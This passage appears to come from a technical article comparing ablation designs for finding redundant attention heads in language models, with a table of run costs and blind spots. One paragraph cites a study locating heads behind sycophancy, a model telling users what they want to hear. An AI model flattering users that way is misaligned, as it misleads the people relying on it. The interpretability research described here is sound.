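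The assumptions become less plausible as more heads share a function. If any one of m heads is enough to earn the 3 points, each head's main effect is 3 / 2^(m−1), which is 1.5 for two heads, 0.375 for four and 0.023 for eight. Apart from the mean, the eight-head case has 255 Fourier coefficients of equal size, so it is neither sparse nor dominated by low orders. If effects are measured from the intact model instead, the same rule has only one term, an eight-way interaction, and removing fewer than eight of the heads has no effect. A design that removes each head independently with probability 1/2 would remove all eight in only one run out of 256 on average, so a regression could predict almost every score while missing the redundancy.

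Inputs can be this redundant. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises French, whose output would hardly change if one word of a long French sentence were replaced with an English one. The later MLP layers of GPT-2 small may be similarly redundant on the IOI task.

Redundancy among heads is often partial, which makes it easier to find. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), identified three heads that can substitute for one another. Two of them had the largest effects in their layer when ablated alone, so a search that ablates one head at a time would still have found those two.

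### Cost and blind spots

The table compares the designs. A run is one evaluation of an ablated model on all the prompts, and the figures for groups assume the researcher already knows the groups.

| Design | Runs | What it could miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Single knockouts | 145 for 144 heads | Redundant heads and all interactions |
| Single knockouts and every pair | 10,441 for 144 heads | Interactions of three or more heads |
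| Full factorial on groups | 32 for five groups | Differences and cancellation within groups |
| Resolution V fraction on groups | 16 for five groups | The same, and two-way interactions mixed with three-way ones |
| Plackett–Burman | 148 for 144 heads | Interactions, which also distort the main effects |
| Balanced random ablations with the Lasso | 100 to 300 for 1,024 heads | Heads with small average effects, and all interactions |
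| SPEX | About 20,000 for 100 parts | Interactions that are not sparse or involve more than five parts |
| ProxySPEX | 5,000 for 96 heads | Interactions whose parts have little effect of their own |

Researchers can combine these designs. For example, 300 random ablations could narrow 1,024 heads to eight, and another 256 runs would then measure every interaction among those eight. The total is 556 runs, about half the number needed to knock out each head individually.

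*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) looks for heads whose removal improves a model. It acknowledges that shortlisting heads by testing them individually can exclude those that help only when ablated together. A failed search therefore doesn't rule out such a combination.

A partial check is to apply MacLeod and colleagues' comparison of joint and separate effects to groups of the discarded heads. The groups must be small enough for the model to keep working, and the check can find redundant heads only if they are in the same group.
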